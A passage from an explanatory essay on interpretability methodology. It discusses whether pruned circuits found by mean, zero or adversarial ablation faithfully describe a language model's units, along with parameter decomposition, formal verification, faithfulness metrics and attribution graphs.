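Some of the method's creators later lost confidence in this line of work. In a comment on the post, Buck Shlegeris writes that its main contribution was negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability a few months later. He doubts that anyone can produce very faithful explanations of anything larger than toy models, and advises researchers to judge methods by how well they perform on practical tasks. In another comment, a team member regrets having thought they knew how to interpret the scores. Drori considers the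 approach promising but "possibly too strict".

### The defence of mean ablation

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fail causal scrubbing. They tested something close to the first condition by forcing every unit in a circuit to take one of two values. This often worked, but some units carry information in the size of their values. For example, one unit in the bracket-counting circuit has three meaningful levels, for text outside a list, in a flat list and in a nested list. Early experiments showed that the second condition was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, which they used instead.

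Redwood Research gave three objections to mean ablation: the average may be a value that the unit never takes, the effect on performance is unpredictable, and ablation removes variation that the network may need. The *Causal scrubbing* appendix illustrates the unpredictable effect with a network that predicts a number, where fixing an irrelevant part at its average happens to raise the prediction. This improves the network's score where it normally guesses too low and lowers it where it guesses too high.

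Gao and colleagues argue in their defence that unusual values should usually hurt a circuit, and that such a value matters only if the circuit depends on the removed unit. They rely on the necessity test to reduce the risk from lost variation. They also have a good argument against a common alternative, which copies values from a paired prompt. In their task about whether a variable holds a set or a string, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. The units that copy the name have the same values in both prompts, so this alternative can't detect their removal.

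Drori found the recorded role changes with zero ablation, so they don't directly refute this defence. But the defence concerns whether ablation inflates a circuit's performance, and the changes show that a unit's role can change while performance stays high.

The invented unit with inputs $+f$ and $-f$ shows how much the choice of replacement matters. Suppose half the sentences are questions, the circuit keeps only $+f$, and a later step uses the unit's value to choose between "?" and ".".

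| What replaces $-f$ | Value on questions | Value on other sentences | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Its average, −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 100% |
| Its value on a random sentence | 1 or 0 | 0 or −1 | 75% |
| Its own value | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The false detector passes under mean ablation as easily as under zero ablation. Random values don't restore the unit's original role, but they lower the circuit's accuracy, so a search would be less likely to select that circuit. They can also hurt a faithful circuit by breaking up combinations of values that normally occur together. Simply switching the removed input back on, as in the last row, fully exposes the false detector.

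### An adversary that chooses what to ablate

A researcher doesn't know in advance which removed units to switch back on, so adversarial ablation uses gradient-based optimisation to search for the combination that changes the output most. The researcher fixes the units to keep, and the optimiser chooses which of the others to ablate and which to leave running. The circuit passes if the output stays nearly the same for every choice.

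Leaving everything on is one of these choices, so the circuit's answers must at least match the full model's. Drori's nonsense circuit would fail on this choice alone. A circuit for a real task could pass it, because the full model answers correctly by its usual route. To make that circuit fail, the adversary would have to find a mixture that turns off the usual route but leaves on the inputs that hide the circuit's signal. Such a mixture probably exists for unit 1455, but nobody has looked for it.

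The idea developed in parameter decomposition, the method that splits weight matrices into simple pieces. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, used random ablations. They gave each piece an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 for a given input, and multiplied it by a random number

$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r, \qquad r \text{ uniform between 0 and 1}.$$

The method leaves a piece with importance $g = 1$ unchanged and can shrink one with $g = 0$ by any amount. Training pushes the importances towards zero while requiring the output to stay about the same. Bushnaq and colleagues used this method to recover the known mechanisms of several toy networks.

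Testing supposedly unimportant pieces with random multipliers can miss the damage caused by removing particular pieces together. Suppose there are 100 pairs of these pieces, and in each pair one piece adds 0.3 to a logit and the other subtracts 0.3. Random multipliers typically change the logit by about 1.2, because most of the effects cancel. An adversarial choice of multipliers can remove all the positive pieces and lower the logit by 30.

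*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* therefore adds adversarial choices to the random ones. In its four-layer model, about 205 of 9,972 active pieces count as important at a typical token. With only those running, the loss on ordinary text is 2.94, compared with 2.71 for the intact model. The adversarial results depend heavily on how long the adversary searches:

| Adversarial steps | Distance from the intact model's predictions (KL divergence) |
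|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Even pieces trained for robustness withstand only a weak adversary. The paper argues that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable, and a commenter on Drori's post explains that this is because an unrestricted adversary can break a faithful circuit by exploiting noise. If 1,000 irrelevant units each raise or lower a logit by 0.01, at random for each input, an adversary that chooses separately for each input can switch off the 500 or so that raise the logit, lowering it by about 5. If the adversary must make one choice for a batch of 100 inputs, the effects mostly average out and it can lower the logit by only about 0.4 on average. The commenter's team therefore allows one choice per batch.

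Any result should state the number of steps and the restriction on the adversary, since either can determine whether a circuit passes. The test also takes a lot of compute, because every step requires another run and another gradient calculation. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey reduce the compute needed for decomposition by looking only for the pieces that process chosen inputs and putting everything else into one large piece. They report that the resulting circuits are reproducible and faithful. For Drori's small circuits, the adversary could work on the existing masks without any decomposition.

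### Circuits with formal guarantees

An adversarial search can miss a damaging choice. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, rule this out for some image networks. They join the circuit and the full network into one larger network, then use verification software to prove that the two outputs stay within a set distance of each other. The proof covers either every input in a small region around known images or every value the removed units could take on inputs from such a region.

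These guarantees also concern outputs. Hadad and colleagues illustrate different meanings of "smallest circuit" with a toy network that happens to show the problem well. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and combines six units by XOR:

| Unit | Computes |
|---|---|
| $v_1$ | $x_2$ |
| $v_2$ and $v_3$ | $x_1$ |
| $v_4$ and $v_5$ | $x_1 \oplus x_2$ |
| $v_6$ | 0 |

In the full network, $v_2$ cancels $v_3$ and $v_4$ cancels $v_5$, so $v_1$ supplies the output, $x_2$. A circuit containing only $v_2$ and $v_4$ also outputs $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$. This circuit is provably correct on every possible input, and removing either unit breaks it, even though other units cancel both of them in the full network. Allowing the removed units to take other values would reveal this difference, because changing $v_1$ alone changes the result.

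Verification takes a lot of computation. Checking every unit once takes as many proofs as there are units, and repeating this until no single unit can be removed may take the square of that number. The published tests use standard small vision models, which are much smaller than a language model with thousands of units per layer.

### Scores for whole circuits

Drori tried to measure a circuit's faithfulness with a single number, its overlap with the units that matter most when ablated one at a time. He distrusts this measure because many of the units missing from his circuits seemed to act like constant biases.

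He saw such units under mean ablation as well as zero ablation. This is slightly puzzling, because mean ablation wouldn't change a unit whose value is truly constant. Perhaps the units take one value on the task's prompts and another on ordinary text, so the overall average is wrong for the task. Averaging over the task's prompts alone would test this. It would preserve what prompts about Leo and Rita have in common, so any remaining importance would reflect differences between the prompts.

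*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* lists six choices behind any faithfulness score: the size of the parts, whether to ablate units or connections, the replacement value, the token positions, whether to remove a signal or restore it, and whether to do this to the circuit or to everything else. Seven earlier studies each used a different combination. The paper argues that the task a circuit has to perform depends partly on the ablation, because replacement values from similar sentences already supply what those sentences share.

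A faithfulness score of 90% therefore means little without these details. It also can't show that each unit kept its role, since a unit's role may change a lot while barely affecting the score.

### Whether attribution graphs have the same problem

An attribution graph traces one prompt through a model and estimates how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. Researchers then trim the weak contributions. Drori expects these graphs to be more faithful than his circuits, because the trimming doesn't directly minimise the loss on a task, but he hasn't checked. The graphs may also be more faithful because the features' values come from a run on the whole prompt before any trimming, so trimming can't change what a feature responds to, whereas a mask can.

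The graphs can also be unfaithful because many use features from cross-layer transcoders, small networks trained to imitate a model's MLP layers with a few active features at a time. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests these transcoders on a toy logical network whose mechanism is known. The transcoder can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts, and the usual penalties for having many active features can encourage this. For example, a model might go from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin", while the graph goes straight from "Dallas" to "Austin". The paper also reports preliminary signs of the problem in real language models, where two kinds of transcoder sometimes imply very different circuits for the same behaviour.

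*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, traces circuits through the model's own MLP neurons instead, which avoids the risk that a substitute network computes things differently. It finds that these neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. The commenter on Drori's post suspects that cancelling ablations may also affect recent work on neurons, but names no study and hasn't verified the suspicion.

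Only Drori's general warning extends to attribution graphs. A graph that gives the right answer may not describe how the model reached it. He suggests looking for graphs that make qualitatively wrong predictions about new prompts, as his second-name circuits did.

### What a name should claim

How much checking a name needs depends on what it is supposed to mean, and researchers can reasonably disagree about that.

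The most cautious view is that a name holds only for a stated model, set of inputs and ablation. This follows from the finding that the ablation helps define the task. Such names are accurate but clumsy, and a name that holds only in a pruned copy is of limited interest to someone who wants to understand the model people use.

Researchers can also treat a pruned circuit as a simplified model, whatever its units did before pruning. Pruning is meant to simplify, and a circuit of ten units can suggest ideas that would be hard to find among thousands. Gao and colleagues' hand-adjusted bracket circuit predicted errors in the full model, but Drori's second-name circuits made wrong predictions on new prompts. A simplified model is useful where someone has tested its predictions, but a name that fits a unit in the circuit may not fit that unit in the full model.

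A stricter standard requires a component's name to describe its role on all text. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* adopts this standard for single weights because a component can have different functions on different inputs. The standard rules out names that fit only one template, but it would leave most components unnamed for now. Splitting a network into better components may not fully solve this. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, some components seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether their input was strongly positive or strongly negative.

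Several explanations may be acceptable as long as they predict what the model does. Shlegeris's advice to judge methods by practical results is in line with this view. Explanations that predict the same answers can still differ in what they predict about interventions. In the XOR network, "the output comes from $v_1$" and "the output comes from $v_2$ and $v_4$" predict the same answer on every input, but they differ about what happens if someone deletes $v_1$ from the full network. The first predicts that the answer is lost, which is correct because the remaining units always give 0.

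For a name that someone will use to edit or monitor the full model, the evidence has to come from the full model. A name that only helps a reader follow a circuit diagram needs less, provided that it says so. Drori's label for unit 1455 is "questions classifier", and he makes clear that it applies only after pruning. Someone who saw just the circuit diagram would miss this. A label that could stand alone would be longer:

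A circuit was extracted from a two-layer weight-sparse model by zero ablation. On short story sentences that end in "?" or ".", unit 1455 of the last MLP output in this circuit is negative for questions and near zero for other sentences. In the full model, the unit's value at the last token does not visibly predict whether such a sentence is a question, and its role there is unknown.

The word "visibly" could be removed once someone has measured the contrast in the full model on a few thousand sentences. Recording the unit's activity on ordinary text might show what it does respond to, and a description of that could replace the last sentence.
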